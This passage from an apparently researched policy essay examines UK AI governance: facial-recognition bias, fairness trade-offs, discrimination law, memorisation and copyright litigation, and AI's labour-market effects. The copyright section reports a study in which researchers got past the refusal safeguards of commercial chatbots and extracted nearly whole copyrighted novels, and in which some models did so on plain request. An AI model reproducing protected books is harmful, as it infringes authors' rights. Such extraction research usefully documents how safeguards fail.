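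The laboratory also had to define "equitable". It counted a system as equitable if groups did not differ, if the differences were not statistically significant, or if they were "inconsequential" for the people concerned. Significance depends partly on the number of volunteers. At 0.85, the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for White women, but the differences were not significant. They might have been significant in a larger sample with the same software. Whether a difference is inconsequential is a judgement about what people should have to tolerate.

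Police chiefs faced that judgement in September 2024, when they learned of the bias. According to documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and a month later the chiefs reversed the decision. Measuring how many of the lost leads were correct would have helped the chiefs, but they would still have had to decide how many people could acceptably be wrongly suspected for each crime solved.

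Police defend these searches by saying that a match is only a lead, which trained officers check before they act. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A year later, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

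Better engineering can remove much of this bias. The database used an old version of the software, and its supplier told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the problem (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which the laboratory found could run accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. This is a good result for the science-first approach. But after the Home Office announced a pilot of the replacement, a parliamentary committee asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether police outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm.

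### When two fair measures conflict

Facial recognition has a right answer, and a good enough system will nearly always find it. Predictions of what people will do are much less accurate, and even a competent auditor can get two conflicting results when checking them.

Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. It flags 80 per cent of those who would reoffend and 20 per cent of those who would not, and these rates are the same in groups A and B. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who would reoffend, which is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows.

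| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged (20%) | 100 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flagged people who would reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The general formula for the share in the last row is:

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

Here p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Although both groups have the same error rates, a flag is right four times out of five in group A but only half the time in group B.

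The court could instead require flags to be equally reliable in both groups. To raise the reliability of group B's flags to 80 per cent while still catching 160 of its 200 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only 40 of the other 800 people, or 5 per cent. It would still wrongly flag 20 per cent of the people in group A who would not reoffend, making them four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

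This happened with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the formula to show why:

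FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool fails to flag. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, this difference in base rates alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

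Chouldechova's theorem is that when base rates differ, a tool whose flags are equally reliable cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. (The formula allows an exception if the flags are never wrong.) Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores, which are estimates of probability and not simple flags. They considered three conditions:

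- Within each group, a score means what it says, so that of the people with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent turn out positive.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Allowing small violations does not remove the conflict, because a tool that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of those two cases. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, so a judge who relied on instinct would face the same conflict. The police software, by contrast, comes close to perfect prediction on good photographs, so most of its bias was a fault that engineers could correct.

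### Why the choice is moral and legal

The two measures protect different interests. Equal false positive rates give innocent people in both groups the same protection from a wrongful flag. Equal reliability lets a judge treat a flag the same way regardless of the person's group. When reliability differs, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

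How much a wrong flag harms someone also depends on what the flag leads to. If judges add a year to the sentence of everyone flagged, the gap between 20 and 5 per cent means that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve, on average, about eight weeks longer than their counterparts in group B. If a flag instead brings help with housing or drug treatment, people flagged wrongly may be better off. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A researcher can calculate the results of using either figure, but someone has to decide how bad it is to imprison a person for an extra year when they would not have reoffended.

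The base rate can itself be disputed. Courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its recorded base rate will be too high. The tool could then pass a test of reliability by predicting whom the police will arrest rather than who will reoffend.

Some of ProPublica's critics argued that reliability was the correct test of bias, and that unequal error rates were a side effect of unequal base rates. That is a serious argument about what a court owes defendants, but neither theorem settles it. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure. Statistics can still narrow the choice without a moral theory, by ruling out any tool that makes more mistakes of every kind in every group than another.

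### Risks and rights

Even an agreed measure of fairness would not account for rights. A typical risk score multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity and adds up the results across everyone affected. One version of a police search tool might send officers to question 100 innocent people a year, spread evenly across the population, while another sends them to only 60, all from one minority. If each visit is equally unpleasant, the second version has the lower score.

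Rights belong to individuals, so each person can demand a justification for limiting theirs, however small the total harm. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act, protects private and family life. A public authority may limit that right only if the law allows it and the limit is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as preventing crime. The authority could not defend the second tool just by pointing out that 60 is less than 100.

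According to Parliament's research office, POST, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25. Of these, 2,067 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. With only ten false alerts, the risk score looks excellent. But Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that officers held him for 30 minutes after the cameras misidentified him, and his legal case against the force was under way in December 2025. His half hour would add very little to a measure of total harm, but a court still has to consider whether the police were entitled to hold him.

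Measurement is still useful in such cases, because judges need to know how often a tool makes mistakes and whether a less intrusive one would work as well. The replacement for the old police algorithm matters legally because it is harder to call a biased tool necessary once a less biased one is available.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argues that AI risk management has become "increasingly unmoored" from protecting rights and safety. It criticises AISI in particular for concentrating on models and on methods that AI companies developed. Drawing on Dobbe, the writers want officials to start from a harm rather than a model. They do not reject risk management, and they accept that some fixes to models work, such as removing the ability to make certain images of child sexual abuse. They favour the US federal rules that make agencies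 assess each use of AI that affects rights or safety. The Trump administration largely kept these rules.

That approach is better than choosing between risks and rights. A regulator with twenty investigators needs to rank a thousand complaints somehow, and probability and severity are sensible criteria. But a low rank does not prove that nobody's rights were infringed.

### What discrimination law asks

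Britain's Equality Act 2010 separates two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An audit can help to show the disadvantage, but not whether the aim was legitimate or whether the employer should have found another way. A gap in results also does not by itself show why someone was treated worse.

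The law can forbid a change that would satisfy a fairness metric. In the court example, the simplest way to equalise reliability is to set a stricter threshold for group B. If the groups are racial, the tool would then be using race to decide whom to flag. The technology department (DSIT) warned in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) that technical corrections which favour disadvantaged groups "may be interpreted as positive discrimination".

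Public bodies must also have due regard to equality when they make decisions. Whether police chiefs met this duty when they lowered the threshold depends on what they knew, what alternatives they considered and what reasons they had. The laboratory's error rates are important evidence only about what the chiefs knew.

Enforcing equality law also depends on somebody bringing a case. In a December 2025 debate, a minister told MPs that the law prevents AI-driven discrimination in decisions about jobs and credit. Sarah Russell, an MP and equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she described, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). Both statements can be true, because a rejected applicant rarely learns how software ranked her, let alone how it ranked everyone else.

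The company Coefficient Systems tested language models for hiring bias that a job applicant cannot see. It had a language model write near-identical CVs for each of four jobs, and gave them names associated with different ethnic groups. It then asked nine language models to rank the CVs, 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering post. Averaging the results across jobs could have hidden much of this bias.

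### Two readings of the minister's remark

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI, he said that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This can be read as proper restraint by a scientific body. The theorems support this reading, since anyone who certifies a tool as unbiased has to choose between measures, and so between groups of people. AISI's researchers have no mandate to make that choice for Parliament and the courts. A company might also use a pass from AISI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The CV audit adds a practical reason, because a model that favours women for one job and men for another has no single level of bias for AISI to report before its release.

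On the other reading, the remark left a gap, as Michael Birtwistle argued in The Independent. AISI could have published error rates for each group and left others to decide what was acceptable. Courts and regulators need those figures, and few claimants could produce them. The difficulty of testing for every use is also less serious than it sounds, because Coefficient's test was simple enough for a small company to run on nine models, and AISI could repeat it for common uses.

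The first reading justifies AISI in not deciding what counts as bias, but it doesn't justify declining to measure it. So whether declining to measure bias left a gap depends on whether Kyle's department was dealing with bias elsewhere, as he claimed.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

Kyle's main example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the government launched in 2023 to pay for new ways of finding and reducing bias. It spent just over £465,000 on four projects, chosen from 75 applications, according to The Open University (2024), one of the winners.

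| Team | System | Finding | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | Predictions that alert tutors to students who may need help | Gender and disability bias that varied between course modules | A framework for universities and a trial dashboard for students |
| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, which judges the tone of financial news | No significant gap between the Global North and South, but inconsistent results on real news | A tool for recording fairness information during development |
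| King's College London | A model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital | Worse results for patients with short records; training data that under-represented women | A redesigned model, with which doctors agreed in about 90% of test cases |
| Coefficient Systems | Language models that rank CVs | Racial and gender bias that changed with the job | An open-source kit for testing recruitment software |

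Some of this useful work went well beyond testing. The King's team found that its model relied too much on coded diagnoses and too little on laboratory results. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines to counter the historical neglect of women's symptoms. The Open University's team chose its measures of fairness by asking which errors harmed students most, and held focus groups to find out whether tutors trusted the predictions too readily. The data protection and equality regulators advised all four teams and learned from them. Given the finding on FinBERT, DSIT slightly overstated the results when it wrote that every project had found some bias. Its summary of the CV audit gives no figures for the size of the gaps.

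The Challenge is weak evidence that the government was dealing with bias. It ended in March 2025, within weeks of Kyle's statement, and did not require anyone to test anything or any employer or hospital to use the tools. That November, an MP asked whether developers should have to disclose biases they discover, as makers of medicines must disclose problems. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited existing law, support for regulators and the finished Challenge, and mentioned AISI only for its work on national security.

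The police audit tests Kyle's claim better. It shows that another part of government could measure bias rigorously without AISI. But the results were slow to reach people who needed them. Home Office ministers knew of the bias from October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, was advising the Challenge's teams at the time but learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

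The government has since accepted that police use of this technology needs its own law. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The plans cover biometrics and similar surveillance technologies, so a job applicant whom a language model ranks low because of her name would still have to discover this and bring a case herself.

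## Copyright: technical evidence and legal decisions

The main complaint from authors, musicians and photographers is that AI companies copied their work to use as training data without asking or paying. An auditor can find bias by running a tool and counting its mistakes, but she has much less to work with on copyright, because the alleged copying happened before there was a model to test.

All or part of a novel can be present in three places: an AI company's training data, the weights of the model trained on it (the numbers that determine how the model responds), and the text the model produces for users. Each raises a separate legal question. Testing the finished model can detect passages in its output and give good evidence of text stored in the weights, but it reveals much less about the training data.

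The usual remedy also does little for the author. If a safety team trains the chatbot to refuse, or filters its answers, the chatbot stops printing pages from the novel and scores better on the next test. But she still hasn't been paid a licence fee, and she has lost the easiest evidence that the company used her book.

Copyright was therefore an unlikely subject for AISI from the start, and it is easy to see why the 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped it. But technical research has proved useful in copyright disputes, mainly through work on memorisation, in which a model stores training text closely enough that someone can extract it.

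### How researchers measure memorisation

In court, authors have described language models as giant copying machines, while companies have said that models contain only statistical correlations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested both descriptions on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The books came from Books3, an unauthorised collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training.

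Their method has five steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and split it in half.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens and record the probability it assigns to the token that really comes next. Add that token to the text, record the probability of the following one, and continue to the end of the passage.
3. Multiply the 50 probabilities together. The result is the chance that the model, given the first half, would produce the second half exactly.
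4. Move ten characters further into the book and start again. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.
5. Calculate how much of the book falls inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

In symbols, if x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the tokens of the passage, the probability in the third step is:

p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

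Chance matches are extremely rare because p is the product of 50 token probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would reproduce the continuation about once in a thousand trillion attempts, rising to about once in 200 at 90 per cent per token. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. A model that merely writes good English would almost never reach that average over 50 tokens.

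They checked this with two kinds of control. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue only widely repeated passages in the book they tried, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. These controls make it hard to dismiss the high scores as luck.

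The table shows what share of two books each of three models could continue at different levels of probability. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
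| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, against 4 to 6 per cent for models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. A copyright claim is about a particular work, so an average across many books would be of little use to a rightsholder such as Orwell's estate. Across random passages from Books3, the same Llama model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent, and a company can use a figure like that to describe memorisation as a rare bug.

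The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output, supplying a new chapter heading whenever it stopped. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They stress that this is an extreme case.

Meta trained its Llama models on a collection that included *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued the company over training. The models can reproduce almost none of the novel, so a test for memorisation would find next to nothing, although the copying Kadrey complained of had taken place. A company may therefore have copied a book even if its model scores low on such a test. A high score is not quite proof that the company copied the book itself, because famous passages also circulate on other websites.

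Scores also depend on settings such as prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts from the book, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold for memorisation, so they treat their results as a lower bound.

They think the findings help both sides in court. A model that has memorised most of a novel may legally be a copy of it, and a company that lets people download the model may be distributing copies. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order the destruction of infringing material. But memorisation varies so much between books that authors would struggle to sue as a group. There are also easier ways to pirate a book, and a user who runs thousands of prompts to get one page may also share the blame.

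Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, so a regulator who wanted less memorisation could require them to do so. This is the strongest argument for a technical approach to copyright, but it applies only to what the model stores and outputs.

### What commercial chatbots reproduced

Companies could reply that the public uses finished products with safeguards, not bare models on a researcher's computer. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested that reply in *Extracting books from production language models*, using four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until the model refused or finished, or the budget ran out. They counted only long stretches of text that matched the original almost word for word.

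Given only a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8 per cent of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, having reproduced 4.0 per cent.

Those figures are the most dramatic in the study, and they are weak evidence about a typical book. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10 per cent or less of the text, though Claude printed almost all of two. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the companies. All four models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026. The study does establish that the safeguards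 on models sold to the public in 2025 could fail to prevent the reproduction of almost an entire novel.

### Munich and London

In the United States, courts had decided two cases on training language models by the time Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Both judges held, with limits, that training could be fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Both also noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Evidence like Cooper's and Ahmed's might have changed that part of the argument, but probably not in Kadrey's case.

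A regional court in Munich has been more receptive. In November 2025, it ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Simple prompts were enough to make the model produce the protected text. As Ahmed and colleagues summarise the ruling, both the extracted text and the version memorised in the model can be infringing copies. If higher courts agree, filtering the model's output will not end the infringement, because the copy will still be in the weights. The German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that OpenAI's appeal was still under way at the end of July 2026.

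By then, the same court had ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published in The Freelance, a newsletter from the National Union of Journalists' London freelance branch, reported that the judges heard some of the academic research on extracting training data. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. They found that Suno had infringed copyright by training on the songs in the United States, by offering the model to the public, and through its output. Suno can still appeal.

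The claim about training depended more on law than on computer science. The judges first had to decide whether they could rule on copying in another country, and they found a basis for doing so in German legislation on collecting societies. They then discussed American fair use for 30 pages. Suno had scraped the songs from YouTube by getting round download restrictions, so it had no lawful access to them, and no measurement of the model could have established this.

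Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, so it abandoned this claim, its main one, before the judge could rule on it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty also dropped its claims about the model's output. Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at the firm Taylor Wessing, told Breese that this too was for lack of evidence.

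That left the claim of secondary infringement, which means importing, possessing or dealing in an article while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. The law firm Ward Hadaway explains that she found the trained model did not store or reproduce Getty's works, so it was not an infringing copy. Getty won only a limited point on trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion produced some pictures with features resembling its watermark.

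The Munich court that ruled on Suno and the London court that ruled on Getty's case were looking at different models, works and evidence. They describe AI models very differently, and The Freelance considers that the Munich ruling directly contradicts the London one. But if Llama 3.1 70B can contain nearly all of one book and almost nothing of another, then a music model may well contain "Forever Young" while an image model contains none of the photographs in Getty's case. On that view, judges have to decide for each work whether a model is a copy, and technical evidence becomes more useful to them.

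Getty received permission on 16 December 2025 to appeal on secondary infringement in its London case against Stability AI, as the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn reported in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but it leaves other questions open, as Pinsent Masons pointed out in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The most important is whether a company that trains a model in Britain needs permission for the works it copies. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the judge had wording added to her order to make clear that she had not ruled on that claim.

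*Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025. A novelist can't afford that, even if a picture agency can. Better tests could make some of the evidence cheaper, but a claimant would still need the company's records to learn what it copied and where. British creators have therefore concentrated on seeking a legal duty to disclose training data.

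### British policy from 2024 to 2026

Copyright is a good test of displacement because Britain built up its safety institute while it tried and failed to settle the copyright question. The Lords committee that criticised the government's narrow view of safety in February 2024 had also asked for better protection of copyright holders. That December, ministers opened a consultation. Their preferred option was an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works for training unless the owner had opted out. For creators, this reversed the usual rule that anyone who wants to copy a work must ask first.

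The dispute moved to Parliament in 2025 with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. Peers led by Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords, added amendments that would have made AI companies disclose the works they used. The government had the Commons remove them, and peers sent back new versions several times. The bill became law that June without a disclosure requirement. Ministers agreed only to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

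Before that report came out, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own in March 2026. The committee rejected the idea that British copyright law was outdated. According to the technology law society SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), it said the problem was widespread unlicensed copying and developers' secrecy, which leave owners unsure whether anyone has used their work and unable to enforce their rights. It asked ministers to rule out the opt-out exception, legally require transparency about training data, and protect performers against unauthorised digital replicas. It also wanted them to support a licensing market that small creators could use.

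The committee concluded that the government's mixed public messages and drawn-out consultation had undermined trust, which had stalled licensing and investment. A company has little reason to buy a licence while ministers are considering whether to let it copy works without paying.

On 18 March, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option without choosing a replacement. It said in its report that it needed to do more work before deciding on a long-term approach, and it has kept to this position since. In August, it replied to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had passed 10,000 signatures and called for a duty to disclose training data. Ministers said they were considering such a duty as part of a review of how creators can control the use of their work online. They said they would not change copyright law unless confident that the changes were workable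 and would support "the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy".

After the reorganisation of July 2026, it was unclear who was in charge of copyright. The business department had replied to Phelan, but Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the culture department on 13 October to ask which minister was responsible. Her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked when ministers would start the consultation on digital replicas that they had scheduled for the summer.

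### Whether safety work caused the delay

None of these documents blames safety work. The Lords committee blamed indecision, and the government said it had to satisfy two industries, which gives each something close to a veto. AI developers want to use large amounts of material free or cheaply, while publishers, record companies and artists want to be asked and paid. Dinenage told ALCS, the authors' collecting society, that the breadth of creators' concern was "striking" and went well beyond famous critics such as Elton John and Paul McCartney (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026). Ministers would have faced the same choice between the two industries if AISI had never existed.

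Parliament also paid attention to copyright, which was the subject of a public consultation, months of argument between the two Houses, a report that ministers were legally required to write and at least one full committee inquiry. Over the same period, the government passed no law on frontier AI. If the two subjects were competing for legislative time, copyright probably got more of it, though with few results.

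Some evidence does point the other way. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reported that in October the government added a clause to its cyber security bill that would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers wrote that clause within months of the summer's attacks by AI agents, while a duty to disclose training data was still under review after almost two years. A government can evidently move fast when it sees a security threat. But copyright policy had stalled long before the attacks, so this difference in speed is evidence of the government's priorities in 2026, not of what delayed the policy in 2025.

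Copyright was also missing from the most thorough parliamentary proposals on AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, sets out ten gaps in British law, such as the lack of legal powers to get access to models, but none of the ten headings mentions copyright. This omission was fairly harmless because Dinenage's committee was pursuing copyright at the same time.

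A technical framing may also have slowed the policy less directly. The opt-out would have depended on technical tools for marking works that developers must not use, and the government's current review covers technical standards as well as best practice in disclosure. Ministers can study these for years without deciding whether a company needs permission. This resembles the argument Yew and Judge found in AI companies' statements, that the science is too immature for a law. Disclosure does raise real difficulties, since creators disagree about what developers should disclose, and a list of several billion web pages might be of no use to an illustrator. But whether developers must ask permission is a separate question, and ministers don't need engineers to answer it as they do for disclosure.

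### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

In the autumn of 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, turned the displacement argument upside down. Critics had said that work on safety pushed copyright aside. Narayan used copyright to explain why Britain did not need a law on frontier AI. At the Labour conference, he based his claim that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence partly on the view that it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture" in the UK, because of the copyright position. (The transformer is the design behind almost all large language models.)

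John Buyers, the lawyer at CMS who told Breese that the minister was overstating the law, thought the minister was really describing a commercial problem. Buying rights to the enormous amount of text a frontier model needs is difficult and expensive. A developer can lawfully train in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses unlicensed material, the owners may sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Schmid said he knew of no leading British case on training with copyright-protected material.

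Buyers is right that the risk of being sued differs from a prohibition, since a company with enough money could pay for licences or damages. Getty's experience also suggests that the law does little to restrain a company that trains its model abroad. And copyright law would be an odd way to control dangerous AI even if Narayan had described it correctly. It distinguishes between models by who owns the training text, so a developer with all the necessary licences could build a dangerous system without infringing, while a harmless model trained without them would infringe.

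Narayan's argument also conflicts with his own plans. He told the same audience that Britain had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and that he hoped for a single-digit number of gigawatts by the end of the decade so that the country could build a minimal AI capability of its own. If copyright law makes building this capability illegal, the government will have to change the law or pay for licences, and it has put off deciding which. If the law allows it, the supposed ban on superintelligence does not exist.

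In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a different reason for not passing an AI law. He said Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Unlike Narayan's argument, this one would apply equally to a law requiring foreign companies to disclose what they had copied.

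## Jobs and the people who prepare training data

A novelist whose book was used to train a chatbot can sue over a property right, but the people who labelled violent text for its filter and the shop staff who lost their jobs to the chatbot have to rely on employment law and whatever bargaining power they have. Governments have studied the threat to jobs at length but have given much less attention to data workers, who are paid to label, rate or filter the material that trains AI systems.

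### Employment and pay

The charge of omission is weakest on employment. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and copyright from the 2026 International AI Safety Report but kept five pages on labour markets. They estimate that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 per cent in emerging ones, include tasks that general-purpose AI could perform or assist. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that, since late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen among early-career workers but held steady or grown among older ones. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 per cent.

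Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs, and Bengio and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. They also acknowledge large gaps in the evidence. Few countries record who uses AI in which occupation, researchers have done little work on the jobs that AI creates, and studies of retraining show mixed results. They discuss remedies such as slowing deployment to give workers time to adapt and designing AI to create new tasks for people. Their labour section does not mention trade unions, collective bargaining or data workers.

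The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published on 28 January 2026, reviews much of the same evidence. Between 2022 and 2025, job adverts fell by 38 per cent in highly exposed occupations and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024 alone. But hospitality, where AI can do little of the work, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab think interest rates may explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. Rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and most affected finance, information and professional services, which are also among the industries most exposed to AI.

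The Danish research is the best causal evidence because it followed workplaces that had adopted AI instead of inferring adoption from job titles. It found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI every day. But it dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents companies use now.

Since then, many economists have called for action before the evidence settles. In July 2026, more than 200 called for urgent policies, warning that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*). Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* more cautiously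 recommends targeted policies over sweeping ones, because the effects will be uneven. These arguments address how to act under uncertainty but do little to reduce it.

### How a test becomes an estimate of exposed jobs

Most of these studies depend on exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could perform or assist. A simple version has four steps:

1. List the tasks that make up the occupation. Researchers often use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations.
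2. Rate each task from 0 (AI is no help) to 1 (AI can do it), either by judgement or by testing a model.
3. Multiply each rating by the share of working time that the task takes.
4. Add up the results.

In symbols, with w for the share of time and r for the rating:

E = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The retailer's customer service staff might score as follows.

| Task | Share of the week | Rating | Contribution |
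|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Writing up calls | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Settling disputed refunds | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Calming angry customers and training new staff | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure of the job | | | 0.725 |

If a new model can settle every disputed refund, the score rises to 0.85, even though the shop itself hasn't changed. National estimates are just as sensitive to assumptions about AI. In March 2024, IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* estimated that 11 per cent of British tasks were exposed to existing generative AI, or 59 per cent if companies integrated it more deeply.

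The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses a different method. To measure how exposed each occupation is to AI, the IMF compares what AI can do with the human abilities the occupation needs, weighted by their importance and complexity. It then considers the setting of the work, including how serious a mistake would be, to judge whether AI is more likely to help workers or replace them. By this method, 35 per cent of British workers are in exposed jobs where AI would probably help them, and 32 per cent are in exposed jobs where it might replace them. British officials warn that researchers have not extensively checked such measures of exposure against what later happened to the jobs.

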